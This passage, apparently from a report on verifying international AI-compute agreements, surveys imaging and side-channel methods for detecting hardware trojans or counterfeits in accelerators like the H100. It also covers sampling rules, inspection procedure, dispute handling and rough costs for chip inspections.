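Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, relies on silicon's transparency at wavelengths above roughly 1,000 nanometres. Infrared light enters through the back of the die, reflects off the metal nearest the transistors and returns to a camera. An ordinary digital camera with its infrared filter removed can record the image. The die has to be mounted face down with its back exposed, which is common in high-performance packages. Inspectors would first have to take off an accelerator's heat sink and clean the silicon.

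The wavelength limits the resolution to about one micrometre, which is enough to see memory blocks, input and output circuits and areas of dense logic, but not individual gates on a modern chip.

By 2024, Huang had built a machine that focuses and scans automatically. According to *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, a post on his blog, bunnie studios, it takes seconds per square millimetre. At five seconds each, scanning an H100-sized die would take a little over an hour.

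An infrared image would be a good way to check whether a chip is the declared model. An inspector could compare the chip with a genuine H100 and count its processing blocks, without needing a layout file. An A100 relabeled as an H100 would fail at once. A replica would also fail unless it reproduced the position of every large block, which the H100's dimensions make difficult on SMIC's current process.

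Small trojans are harder to detect. The H100 has 98 million transistors per square millimetre, so a spot one micrometre square contains about 100. A trojan with 25 simple gates would fill roughly one such spot, and swapping two cells would leave almost no trace. Huang acknowledges that infrared light also cannot reveal dopant changes.

Huang therefore proposes combining the images with electrical self-tests. Many chips have a scan chain, a path that lets a tester load values into the chip's registers and read back the results. A trojan could detect the test and imitate a clean circuit while it runs, but it would need extra gates to do so. If the test is complicated enough, those gates should take up enough space to show up in the images.

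The amount of space left for hidden logic depends on the manufacturing process. bunnie studios estimates that on a 22 nm chip, the images can limit hidden logic to a couple of dozen flip-flops, each of which stores one bit. On the most advanced chips, the scan test would have to force a cheater to add hundreds of gates for the change to show in the images. Manufacturers usually keep their scan tests secret and often disable the scan chain before sale, so an agreement would have to require access to both. A governance chip with a polished back and an open scan test would suit this method much better than an accelerator.

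### X-rays

X-rays have much shorter wavelengths than infrared light and can pass through both silicon and wiring, so they could in principle show a complete circuit in three dimensions. The obstacle is the number of photons needed. *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* explains that for a given volume of a thin sample, this number rises with the inverse fourth power of the resolution, so an image ten times as sharp needs 10,000 times as many photons. In a tabletop instrument, a sharper image also needs a smaller X-ray source, and a source ten times smaller produces photons at most a hundredth as fast, so the scan would take about a million times as long.

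Commercial scanners typically resolve details of 300 nanometres to one micrometre, according to Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*. These researchers, most of them at NIST, aimed an electron microscope's beam at a thin layer of platinum on the back of a chip, and the platinum gave off X-rays from a spot less than 100 nanometres wide. With a new detector, they reached a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres and scanned an area of about 25 by 10 micrometres in just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 hours for an older detector.

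Fonseca and colleagues imaged a sample from a 130 nm process that they had thinned to about 12 micrometres. They calculate that they could have obtained a similar image in less than two hours. But a resolution of 75 nm is far too coarse for an H100, because its finest wires are narrower than that.

The sharpest X-ray images come from synchrotrons, particle accelerators the size of a large building that produce very intense X-rays. Researchers there use ptychography, in which they move the sample through the beam in small overlapping steps and calculate an image from the scattered X-rays. Repeating this at many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

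Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports imaging part of a commercial chip, made with a 7 nm process, at a resolution of 4 nanometres, which is fine enough to show individual transistors. The scan left the sample intact, but the chip was destroyed when the researchers used an ion beam to cut out the sample, which was less than 5 micrometres across. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that data collection took 40 hours and could in theory fall to one hour after an upgrade to the Swiss synchrotron.

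Other experiments have covered larger areas in less detail. The *LamNI* instrument tilts a flat sample in the beam, so researchers don't have to cut out a tiny pillar. It imaged a square about 49 micrometres wide on a 16 nm chip, at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. It can cover up to 12 by 12 millimetres by joining scans, which is less than a fifth of the area of an H100's die.

*Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022) gives figures for a better estimate of speed. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory scanned 25 by 93 micrometres of a 16 nm chip in 12.5 hours. At that rate, scanning an H100's die would take about 500 years. A fortyfold gain in speed, like the one expected in Switzerland, would reduce this to about 12 years. The first stage of image reconstruction also took 15 days on eight GPUs, which the paper's method aims to reduce.

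| Method | Detail | Area scanned | Scanning time | Time for 1 mm² at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope, bottom layer only | Vias in a 28 nm chip | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours | 37 hours |
| Infrared light | About 1 µm | Whole chips | Minutes | Seconds |
| Laboratory X-ray | 75–80 nm | 250 µm² | 10 hours | 4.6 years |
| Synchrotron, 16 nm chip | 14 nm per volume element | 2,340 µm² | 12.5 hours | 7 months |
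| Synchrotron, record resolution | 4 nm | Under 20 µm² | 40 hours | Over 230 years |

Recent work has focused on getting more from imperfect scans. In *BeST*, Gruen, Paetzold and colleagues (2026) scanned a commercial 40 nm microcontroller, thinned from the back, at the DESY research centre in Hamburg. The standard method reconstructs each view separately and then combines them, but small errors in the scan positions ruined the resulting image. They recovered the circuit by fitting one three-dimensional model to all the measurements at once. The image covered a square about 42 micrometres wide.

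Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, from the Swiss team that set the record, acknowledge in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) that X-ray methods are still too slow for large-scale chip inspection. They plan to use the regular structure that chip manufacturing produces, which should let them take fewer measurements. That would save time and lower the radiation dose, which matters if the accelerator has to work afterwards.

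For now, a synchrotron could help settle a dispute about one small block of a chip. Imaging a square millimetre would take about seven months at the Argonne rate, or less than a week with the fortyfold gain. The chip would also have to go to one of the world's few suitable facilities, so the parties would need to agree on who transports and guards it.

### Comparing a chip with a secret layout

Every comparison except a check of the model needs a golden reference. The best one is the layout file, which Nvidia and Huawei would want to keep from rivals.

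The comparison needs much less than the full file. Puschner and colleagues published a reduced layout with their images, and Dorschel and colleagues worked from the same data with anonymous cell libraries. The software needs each cell's position and size, and which cells are of the same type. It doesn't need the function of each type, because it can learn what the cells look like from the chip images. A state could therefore hand over a list that labels a cell only as "type 17" and gives its position, and the foundry would not have to reveal its drawings of the cells.

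The inspector's images of every layer contain much of the same information as the layout file, so someone who had them could eventually work out the circuit. To prevent this, the two sides could run the comparison in a shared laboratory, on a computer that both had examined and that had no outside connection. The computer would report only the mismatches, and both sides would watch the stored images and the remains of the chip being destroyed. The inspected state would have to let inspectors examine any mismatch closely, because otherwise it could dismiss a real trojan as dust.

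An anonymous list also gives the state a new way to cheat, because it could prepare the list from the altered layout. The chip would then match the list, but neither would match the approved design. To prevent this, reviewers can record a hash of the complete layout file during the design review. Later, with both sides present, an agreed program would check the file against that hash and produce the anonymous list from it.

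If the state won't allow even that, it could divide the layout into small squares and give inspectors a hash of each one in advance. Inspectors would choose some squares after the imaging, and the state would reveal only those. This would be a good way to detect changes spread across the die but a poor way to detect a trojan in one place. Revealing 5 per cent of the squares would give inspectors a 5 per cent chance of seeing the trojan, so the state would have to reveal every square that contained a governance function.

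Inspectors can also compare chips with each other, which doesn't require a layout. A difference between two Ascend 950s would show that the foundry had used more than one version of the masks. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) warns that a foundry could use separate masks to alter only part of a batch. Comparing chips could reveal such a change, but not a trojan that was in every chip.

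American inspectors checking H100s in China could ask Nvidia for the layout or use an H100 bought at home as the reference. China would have no equivalent source for checking H100s in American data centres. It could take apart H100s it owns and compare the American ones with them, but this would not reveal a flaw in Nvidia's own design, because both sets of chips would have it.

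## Detecting altered circuits from power, timing and emissions

A laboratory can image only a few accelerators, because imaging destroys them. Inspectors can learn something about the rest by measuring side channels, the physical by-products of computing such as power draw, signal delays and radio emissions. A hardware trojan adds gates that leak current, or adds electrical load to the wires it taps, so in principle it disturbs these measurements even while dormant. But the disturbance is hard to detect because the measurements usually vary much more between genuine chips.

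### From a few destroyed chips to a test for the rest

*Trojan Detection Using IC Fingerprinting* (Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues, 2007) sets out the basic method. The laboratory takes a few chips from a batch, feeds them the same inputs and records their power draw over time. It then confirms that none of those chips had a trojan by stripping their layers and comparing scans of them with the original masks (UNM lecture slides, *HOST Hardware Trojans III*, 2017). If the destroyed chips were clean, their recordings become the reference for every other chip in the batch. This reference describes what all chips of one design have in common, unlike the fingerprints used to identify individual accelerators.

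The laboratory can remove most random measurement noise by repeating each recording and averaging the results. Process variation remains, because it affects a given chip in the same way every time. The laboratory therefore has to learn how genuine chips differ from one another.

Suppose each recording consists of d power readings, and write xᵢ for the list of readings from trusted chip i. With N trusted chips, the mean trace is

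μ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N.

The covariance matrix S shows how much each reading varies from chip to chip and which readings rise and fall together:

S = Σ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ / (N − 1).

For a new chip with readings x, the distance D from the trusted group is given by

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ).

With only one reading, D is the number of standard deviations between the new chip's reading and the average. If inspectors rejected every chip more than three standard deviations away, about 270 of 100,000 genuine chips would fail.

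The covariance can reveal a trojan that no single reading would. Suppose the power draw of genuine chips has a standard deviation of 5 per cent and a trojan adds 0.1 per cent, which shifts a single reading by only 0.02 standard deviations. A chip that draws more power in one test usually draws more in others, so the ratio of two readings might have a standard deviation of only 0.02 per cent. A trojan that adds current in just one of the two tests would then shift that ratio by five standard deviations. Agrawal and colleagues search for such combinations of readings by projecting the recordings onto directions in which genuine chips hardly differ.

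Agrawal and colleagues tested the method on simulated encryption circuits with process variation of up to 7.5 per cent. According to UNM, the trojans ranged from 0.01 to 10 per cent of the circuit's size. Agrawal and colleagues reported detecting trojans that were 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the size of the main circuit.

A treaty laboratory would need enough trusted chips to estimate S. Ten chips can differ from their average in at most nine independent ways, so the laboratory would have to reduce thousands of readings to nine numbers or fewer before it could calculate D. Destroying more chips would help, but certifying each H100 by imaging would take more than a month.

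If the inspected state chose the reference chips, it could also widen the accepted range by picking genuine chips that varied unusually widely, and an altered chip might then fall within that range. Inspectors should choose the reference chips themselves.

### Signal delays

A trojan that is tiny compared with the whole chip may still noticeably slow the one signal path it touches. Jin and Makris (2008), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint*, tested this on a simulated encryption chip with about 3,100 gates, using a 130 nm cell library from SMIC. They applied 163 test patterns and recorded the delay at each of 64 outputs. For each output, they condensed the delays to three numbers, which they used as coordinates to plot 990 genuine chips as points in space. They drew the smallest convex shape around each output's points and flagged any new chip that fell well outside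 at least one of the 64 shapes.

The method detected all 600 chips with a four-gate comparator, a trojan that took up 0.13 per cent of the circuit, but only 36 per cent of the chips with a larger, 24-gate counter. The comparator added a gate to a signal path, while the counter only read a signal from a wire, slowing it slightly. A trojan that blocks pulses on their way to a usage meter would resemble the comparator, and one that leaks a key by radio could resemble the counter. Jin and Makris used all 990 genuine chips to draw the shapes and did not report how many new genuine chips would fail the test.

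Their simulation also assumed that delays could be measured precisely. UNM describes a later method with an on-chip timer that resolves about 25 picoseconds. The A2 trojan slowed the wire it tapped by only 1.2 picoseconds, so one reading from such a timer would probably miss the delay.

### Leakage, emissions and reflected radio waves

Switched-off transistors still leak a little current, so even a dormant trojan usually draws some power. In an experiment described in slides from UNM, Aarestad and colleagues imitated trojans on 45 real chips from a 65 nm IBM process by drawing an extra 8 to 62 microamps at nine places. They measured the current at four supply points on each chip. Comparing the four currents helped distinguish a local disturbance from higher leakage across the whole chip, and on-chip calibration circuits improved detection further. But the experiment varied current, not the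 number of gates, so its sensitivity is hard to compare with the other results.

Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans*, tried two radio methods on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a user can rearrange by loading a file. They started with an encryption circuit that contained a trojan, then removed only the trojan. This made the test demanding, because the two versions had no other differences.

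One method measured the chip's radio emissions. With a threshold that flagged no clean circuits, it detected an active trojan in 70 per cent of measurements but a dormant one in only 15 per cent. A threshold that caught every dormant trojan would also have flagged half of the measurements of clean circuits.

The other method, backscattering, sent a 3 GHz radio signal towards the chip and measured the reflection. A gate's electrical resistance depends on whether its output is 0 or 1, so switching changes how the chip reflects radio waves. Each change lasts for the rest of the clock cycle, while the burst of current that causes ordinary emissions is very brief. Nguyen and colleagues learned the pattern of the clean circuit on one board, then measured each circuit 20 times on each of nine other boards. The test correctly passed all 180 measurements of the clean circuit and flagged all 540 measurements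 of circuits with one of three dormant trojans.

The size of the trigger largely determined whether backscattering worked, because a trigger reacts to its inputs even while the payload is dormant. Triggers that took up 0.15 per cent of the circuit were detected every time, but detection became much less reliable at 0.08 per cent. The trigger at that smallest size monitored 32 wires, whereas A2 needs to monitor only one.

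Inspectors can also combine several kinds of measurement. A chip with fast transistors usually leaks more current, so a chip that leaks more without running faster looks suspicious. In simulations, combining heat maps with power measurements has revealed trojans drawing as little as 0.05 per cent of the total power.

### Sensors inside the package

An outside probe receives a blurred signal, partly because capacitance on the chip smooths out rapid changes in current. A sensor inside the package avoids some of this blurring. *ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) used a high-end FPGA with three logic dies and high-bandwidth memory on an interposer, a layout similar to an accelerator's. One die served as the trusted inspector. It drew current in pulses at chosen frequencies, and 32 sensors on the same die measured how the voltage responded. All the dies share power wiring, so a change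 to a neighbouring die slightly alters the response.

The sensors detected a dormant trojan in an encryption circuit on the next die, and repeated measurements of the clean version stayed within the normal range. They also detected an increase in the number of links between two dies from 129 to 133. However, the researchers compared designs on the same FPGA, so the experiment doesn't show whether a trojan's effect would stand out from the differences between chips. The method also needs trusted measurements of the correct design.

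Existing accelerators were not built with these sensors for inspectors to use, and a state could alter any sensor it made itself. It would be better to put the sensors on a jointly reviewed governance chip, which would have to be in the same package as the accelerator's compute die so that the two share power wiring.

### Working without a trusted chip

*TroLLoc* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a golden chip, meaning a trusted reference, as impractical when the foundry is untrusted. It adds that process variation and measurement noise make a trojan's effects harder to observe in advanced chips. An inspector who can't certify a reference chip by imaging needs another baseline for comparison.

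One option is to compare the chip's behaviour at different moments. In *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) measured radio emissions at 64 points over an FPGA, placed a probe near the most active area, and recorded emissions while an encryption circuit processed 1,000 inputs. Software turned each recording into a picture of energy by time and frequency, reduced it to a single number, and checked whether the numbers fell into one group or two. The clean circuit produced one group, while each of the four versions containing a trojan produced two because the trojan was active in some recordings and dormant in others.

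This method would be of little use against a state that leaves its trojan off during inspections. A trojan that is rarely active might also pass. One of the four trojans was active in about 11 per cent of the recordings, and the software put 21 per cent of all recordings in the second group, just above the 20 per cent below which Tahghigh and Salmani treat a chip as unsuspicious. Two of the four trojans also switched off encryption, which anyone checking the output would notice.

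A GPU has many copies of the same circuit, so an inspector could run the same task on each of an H100's 132 active processing blocks and look for a block that behaves differently. This could expose a change to one block but not a change to all of them. It also would not work for a single central meter, because the die has no second copy to compare it with.

Inspectors could also compare many chips with one another. *A Novel Golden-Chip-Free Clustering Technique Using Backscattering Side Channel for Hardware Trojan* (Nguyen, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2020) groups chips by the radio waves they reflect. A related dissertation, *New side-channel and techniques for hardware trojan detection* (2020), presents such grouping as a way to help laboratories that take chips apart. The laboratory could image one or two chips from each group instead of choosing at random. Grouping, like comparing images of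 chips, can't reveal a trojan that is in every chip.

The last option is to compare the chips with a simulation of the approved design. UNM describes a method by Ismari and colleagues in which inspectors average the path delays of many chips. Averaging reduces random variation but not the delay added by a trojan present in every chip. With 10,000 chips, a random variation of 5 per cent would fall to 0.05 per cent. This is attractive for a treaty because the method would detect a trojan even if it were in the whole production run. However, averaging would not remove errors in the simulation or distortions that the factory repeats on every chip, and the inspectors would need the layout and an on-chip timer.

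### Finding a small trojan among 80 billion transistors

| Method | Hardware | Smallest change detected |
|---|---|---|
| Power traces | Simulated encryption circuits | 0.01 to 0.1% of the circuit |
| Path delays | Simulated encryption chip | 0.13% if the trojan is in a signal path |
| Heat and power maps | Simulated chips | 0.05% of total power |
| Radio emissions | FPGA | Trigger of about 0.3%, found 15% of the time while dormant |
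| Reflected radio waves | FPGA | Dormant trigger of 0.15% |
| Sensors on a neighbouring die | Three-die FPGA | Dormant trojan of unreported size, or four extra links |
| Emissions without a reference | FPGA | Trojan active in about 11% of recordings |

These percentages look small because the circuits were small. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues, 2015) reports that side-channel analysis can usually detect trojans no more than three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the design. On an H100, that limit would be 8 million to 80 million transistors. A 25-gate trojan needs about 100 transistors. If every transistor drew an equal share of the chip's 700 watts, it would draw less than a microwatt.

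Agrawal and colleagues expected this problem. They wrote that finding even smaller trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require changing how engineers design them. An H100 has hundreds of times as many transistors as the chips they had in mind.

Testing one part of the chip at a time improves the ratio. Each of the 144 processing blocks on a full H100 die has at most about 560 million transistors. If the inspector could run one block and silence everything else, a limit of one part in 10,000 would correspond to about 56,000 transistors. A probe 1.25 millimetres wide, like the one Tahghigh and Salmani used, would cover about 120 million transistors and lower the limit to about 12,000, if it picked up nothing from outside that spot. To find a 100-transistor trojan at the same sensitivity, the inspector would have to isolate blocks of no more than a million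 transistors, and the H100 would contain 80,000 of them.

The inspected state and the chip's designer would both have to cooperate. Inspectors would need to know where each block is, how to send test inputs to it through the scan chain, and how to stop the clock or cut the power to the other blocks. They would also have to remove the heat sink to place a probe near the die, and run the chip slowly or cool it another way. Even then, the other blocks may still leak current, and a trojan might have its own power switch that removes most of its leakage while it is dormant.

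A separate governance chip would make trojans much easier to detect. If it had a million transistors, a 100-transistor trojan would be at the detection limit without any further division of the chip. Some trojans would still escape detection. Dubrova and colleagues expect changes to the dopants of a few transistors to affect side channels too little to be detected, and exchanging two or three standard cells adds no gates.

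### Tests on real GPUs

The most relevant recent GPU work, *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), checks whether a program running on a GPU behaves as expected, rather than whether the circuit has been altered. It divides the program into short segments, with small marker programs showing where each begins and ends. For each segment, it records performance counts, such as the number of instructions and memory reads, and compares them with records from trusted runs.

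ShadowScope was tested on a V100, an older data-centre accelerator, and an RTX 4060 graphics card. It detected four kinds of attack, including corrupted memory and programs diverted from their intended course. In controlled conditions, its best detection rate was 100 per cent and its lowest false-alarm rate was zero. But ShadowScope validates running programs and does not search for trojans. It also relies on the chip's own counters and assumes the attacker is a remote user without special privileges. In treaty verification, the potential attacker is the chip's owner, who may have altered those counters.

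The work also suggests why power and radio measurements would be difficult on an accelerator. Almusaddar and colleagues cite studies of small devices in which the useful signal was less than a thousandth as strong as the noise, and a GPU also runs thousands of overlapping threads. None of the trojan-detection experiments above used a real data-centre accelerator, and no public test on one appears to exist. The closest hardware was the three-die FPGA, which the researchers could reprogram with a known trojan. Researchers can't alter a finished H100 this way, so a proper trial would need a manufacturer to produce altered accelerators.

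### Where inspectors could use these measurements

Until such a trial takes place, side channels are best used to screen many units cheaply for large differences. A metered power supply and a fixed workload can expose a power-hungry replica. They might also reveal an extra processing block if it is running during the test. Such a block could account for up to 0.7 per cent of an H100's transistors. A chip that passes may still contain a small trojan, so inspectors should not treat the result as proof of a clean circuit.

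The screen would also produce false alarms. If inspectors compared six pairs of currents, as in the experiment on the IBM chips, and set a limit of three standard deviations for each, about 1.6 per cent of genuine chips would fail at least one comparison, or 1,600 in a register of 100,000, assuming the comparisons were independent. Inspectors could retest those chips on a different board to rule out faulty power components, then send a few of those that still stood out for imaging.

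## How many chips to test, and how to protect the sample

Inspectors can run a software test on every accelerator at a site, but they can isolate only a few hundred servers and image only a handful of chips. They therefore have to draw conclusions about a whole register from a small sample, and the state must not be able to influence which units they pick.

### The sampling rule

Suppose a share q of the declared units are bad, meaning fake or altered, and a test recognises a bad unit with probability s. A randomly chosen unit then gives the inspector a detection with probability qs. If n tests are independent, the chance that none of them detects anything is (1 − qs)^n, so the chance of at least one detection is

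P = 1 − (1 − qs)^n.

Solving for n gives n = log(1 − P) / log(1 − qs). For a 95 per cent chance of detection, this is roughly 3/(qs).

| Share of bad units | Chance that the test catches a bad unit | Units to test for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 50% | 598 |

Sampling is much better at catching large frauds than small ones. If 1 per cent of a site's accelerators are bad, an inspector needs about 299 tests for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, whether the site has 10,000 accelerators or 100,000. But a treaty limits the number of chips rather than the share, and 1 per cent of 100,000 is 1,000 accelerators. If only 16 of the 100,000 were bad, the size of the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave undeclared, inspectors would have to test about 17,000 for the same chance of finding one.

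The third row of the table assumes that the test misses bad units at random. If it instead detects half of all kinds of trojan and never detects the other half, a state that uses only one kind has an even chance of escaping detection, and testing 6,000 units instead of 600 won't change that. Adding a second test that works differently would help more than testing more units.

Accelerators in the same server aren't independent draws, because a cheater would probably replace whole servers. If 1 per cent of servers are bad, testing 600 accelerators in 75 servers gives only a 53 per cent chance of finding a bad one. Inspectors should draw 299 servers to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

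### Baker's estimate with today's chip numbers

Baker uses nearly the same rule for "tampering detection inspections". Baker's formula for the number of examinations a year is

n = F · log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N),

where p is the desired chance of detection, M is the number of chips a serious violation needs, N is the number of chips in the pool and F is the number of draws a year. M/N is the share q, and the formula assumes a perfect test.

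In 2023, Baker assumed a pool of 2.5 billion chips, a violation using 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year, and a 90 per cent chance of detection. Under these assumptions, inspectors would need to make 58,000 to 580,000 examinations a year. Baker deliberately overestimated the pool, and the figure is still far too high. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million chips by late 2025. Production has continued to grow, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's accelerators in the third quarter of 2026.

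If the world now has 30 million AI chips, Baker's other assumptions imply only 690 to 6,900 examinations a year. This number is proportional to the number of chips, which nobody knows exactly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a margin of error of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction, leaves out smaller designers and does not subtract retired chips.

The size of the violation matters more. About 1,600 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in a week, and finding one of 1,600 bad chips among 30 million would take 43,000 examinations. A trojan is permanent, so one sample a year might be enough. If the owner can undo a modification after a week, inspectors would need a new sample every week, or 2.2 million examinations a year.

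Baker also estimated how much chip time the interruptions would take up, assuming that each examination idles 100 chips for a day. For a violation of 10,000 chips, the share is 0.006 per cent of the world's AI chip time. The smaller pool doesn't change that share, because the number of examinations falls with the number of chips. For a violation of 1,600 chips, the share rises to 0.04 per cent. Baker put the equivalent cost of nuclear inspections at 0.002 per cent of world output, and made the comparison deliberately harsh on chip inspections by treating AI chips as the whole world economy.

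Staffing looks manageable too. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* calculates that catching a training run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days would require sampling 232,000 chips a year from a world stock of 10 million. If each inspector handled 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. By the same calculation, a cheater gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because each chip could then be picked in more rounds of sampling.

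### Where the rule breaks down

These numbers assume that inspectors are as likely to draw a bad unit as any other. If 1,000 of 100,000 units are bad, a sample of 299 will contain about three of them on average. An operator who learns a day early which units will be sampled needs to replace only those three with genuine accelerators and can leave the other 997 in place.

An operator can also keep bad units from being tested by claiming that they have just left for repair or another site. Baker suggests a minimum holding period between receiving a chip and shipping it on, similar to a method the IAEA uses. The agreement could also count a sampled unit as a failure if the operator doesn't present it within a fixed time.

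A state with ten sites could keep all its altered chips at one of them. If inspectors pick one site at random, they have a 10 per cent chance of visiting the right one, however many chips they test there. They should instead pick chips at random from the national register, then travel to wherever those chips are. Similarly, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* recommends treating companies that each lend a few chips to a secret training run as a single owner.

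Some units also matter far more than others because they are used to check other units. Baker and colleagues suggest that a cluster's main processor could record the identity of every chip in the cluster, so that an unmonitored chip can't join unnoticed. A state that alters this processor could hide many other chips, and a random sample of 299 from 100,000 units would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. Inspectors need a separate list of such units and should test all of them.

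If every chip has the same alteration, any chip drawn will contain it, but a test that misses it in one chip will miss it in all of them. In this case, examining a few chips very thoroughly makes sense. Scher and Thiergart propose comparing a small number of randomly chosen chips with the intended design. If a laboratory took ten such chips apart and recognised every alteration, it would be certain to catch a change present in every chip. Its chance of catching a change would fall to 65 per cent if a tenth of the chips had it, and to 10 per cent if 1 per cent did.

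### An inspection from start to finish

At a hypothetical site with 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers, inspectors arrive at a few hours' notice. As soon as the state receives the notice, it must send a hash of its current register, and from then on nothing may enter or leave. Inspectors seal the loading doors, review the cameras at the exits and count the servers. Baker would also have them watch the doors between rooms, so that staff can't move chips from a room awaiting inspection into one already checked.

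A seal is a numbered closure that shows damage if someone opens it. Scher and colleagues point out that nuclear sites routinely use seals, with more than 23,000 IAEA seals in place.

The two sides draw the sample only after this is done. Each writes down a secret random number and gives the other a hash of it. They then reveal the numbers and add them, and an agreed program uses the sum to pick 299 servers. Neither side can steer the result, because each committed to its number before seeing the other's. The side that reveals second could still withhold its number if it disliked the outcome, so the agreement should treat withholding a number as a failed inspection.

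Mixed pairs of inspectors and site staff go straight to the chosen servers and seal them, after which the rest of the site can return to work. The two sides keep a chain of custody, a signed record of who holds each server and when. They can test the servers in a room on site or take them to a neutral site. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* notes that a neutral site may suit owners who don't want foreign inspectors in their data centres, and that the owner can remove storage drives before the journey. Servers could also be swapped in transit, so inspectors should check the seals and fingerprints on arrival.

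Inspectors use slower tests on smaller samples. Every accelerator at the site runs a quick software test, ideally during the freeze. The 299 drawn servers, which hold almost 2,400 accelerators, then run the demanding workload in isolation, and inspectors compare their fingerprints with the register. Five accelerators then go to the laboratory. Inspectors might choose three at random and two with odd measurements, which are more likely to be counterfeit or modified. The operator shouldn't learn which five were chosen until they are under seal.

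### When testing destroys the chip

Imaging an accelerator destroys it, so the accelerators that remain in use have not been imaged. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of notes from a cryptography workshop, proposes testing a random sample from each batch. The manufacturer registers the whole batch on a public ledger, and a public source of random numbers picks which chips to destroy. The laboratory publishes its results, and then a second random draw assigns the surviving chips to buyers.

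The destroyed chips can represent the survivors because nobody knew in advance which chips would be destroyed. According to the notes, a buyer can't just purchase a few extra chips and test them privately, because the buyer may be colluding with the manufacturer and other people also need to trust the result. A treaty inspector faces the same problem when the same state makes and uses the chips. The second draw would achieve little in that case, but if inspectors fingerprint the whole batch first, they can later confirm that the surviving chips in the racks came from it.

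The notes would also let whistleblowers put down a deposit and name chips for analysis. If 1 per cent of chips are bad, testing one chip named by an informant who is right half the time finds as many bad chips, on average, as testing about 50 chosen at random. In a treaty, the informant would need a secret channel instead of a public deposit.

The workshop left open how to link a partly destroyed chip to its identity. If the laboratory finds a trojan, the state can say that the chip was never its own, and a chip that no longer works can't sign a challenge to prove where it came from. One option in the notes is a hardware watermark. For existing accelerators, both sides could read the number burned into the die and check the chip's fingerprint just before it is opened, then keep it on camera until the last layer has been removed.

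Baker and colleagues suggest speeding up the imaging by stripping each of several chips down to a different layer and scanning the chips in parallel. This works if every chip has the same change. If only one chip in a group of 15 has altered wiring, the laboratory would see it only if that chip was stripped to the altered layer. A suspicious chip should therefore have all its layers imaged, even though this takes longer.

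### False alarms and disputes

Suppose a test wrongly rejects 1 per cent of genuine units. In a sample of 299 from an honest site, about three will fail, and there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one will. A perfect test would have the same chance of finding a bad unit at a site where 1 per cent of the units are bad. A single failure is therefore no evidence of cheating. If inspectors retest each failed unit with a different host and the noise is independent, only about 3 per cent of honest sites would still have a failure. At the site in the example, inspectors would have to retest about 24 of the 2,400 accelerators.

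Disputes over laboratory findings are harder to settle because the analysis destroys the evidence. The workshop notes suggest doing the analysis in public, like some vote recounts. For a treaty, technicians from both sides could watch the same screen and record a hash of each image as the microscope takes it. When the software finds a mismatch, the laboratory should stop and let both sides examine that spot before anyone removes another layer. A second chip from the batch can confirm a change that affects the whole batch, but not one made to a single chip.

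The notes propose that if the organisers plant altered chips to check the laboratory's work, the manufacturer should commit to a hidden list of them beforehand and reveal it after the results are in. The workshop did not decide what should happen if a laboratory misses a planted chip or reports a trojan in one that isn't on the list. A trojan reported in an unlisted chip could be a false alarm or a real one, so the report should lead to a joint examination of more chips from that batch.

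Some disputes will remain unresolved. Under the MIRI draft, a state must switch off hardware that the treaty body can't verify well enough, and inspectors or other approved checks must continually confirm that it stays off. An honest state would then have a strong reason to help clear up a false alarm.

### A rough price

The H100 cost $34,000 when it was released, according to Epoch AI. Spread over four years, that is about $23 a day per chip. Taking the 299 servers out of use for a day would therefore cost about $55,000. If two people spend four hours on each server at $150 an hour each, the labour would cost about $360,000. Five destroyed accelerators would add $170,000.

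The laboratory would cost much more. One fast microscope would need about a year and a half to image every layer of an H100, or seven and a half years for five of them. If a microscope and its staff cost $1 million a year, imaging all five would cost $7.5 million. The whole inspection would then cost about $8 million, or a quarter of 1 per cent of the $3.4 billion price of the site's accelerators. Imaging only the bottom layer would reduce the total to about $1 million but miss changes to the wiring.

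These figures rest on assumed wages and laboratory costs and could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Even so, inspectors would destroy few chips because imaging them takes so long. Buying 299 replacement H100s would cost about $10 million, which a treaty body could afford, but imaging the originals would take about 450 microscope-years. Results for one chip model would apply to every site that uses it, so the parties could spread the laboratory costs over many inspections.

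### Evidence of tampering instead of perfect resistance

Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that governance hardware doesn't have to withstand every attack by a state, as long as an attack leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. Nuclear safeguards similarly use seals that show whether someone has opened a container of uranium, though the seals can't prevent it. A state laboratory can open a chip and edit its circuit with an ion beam, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be economically implausible.

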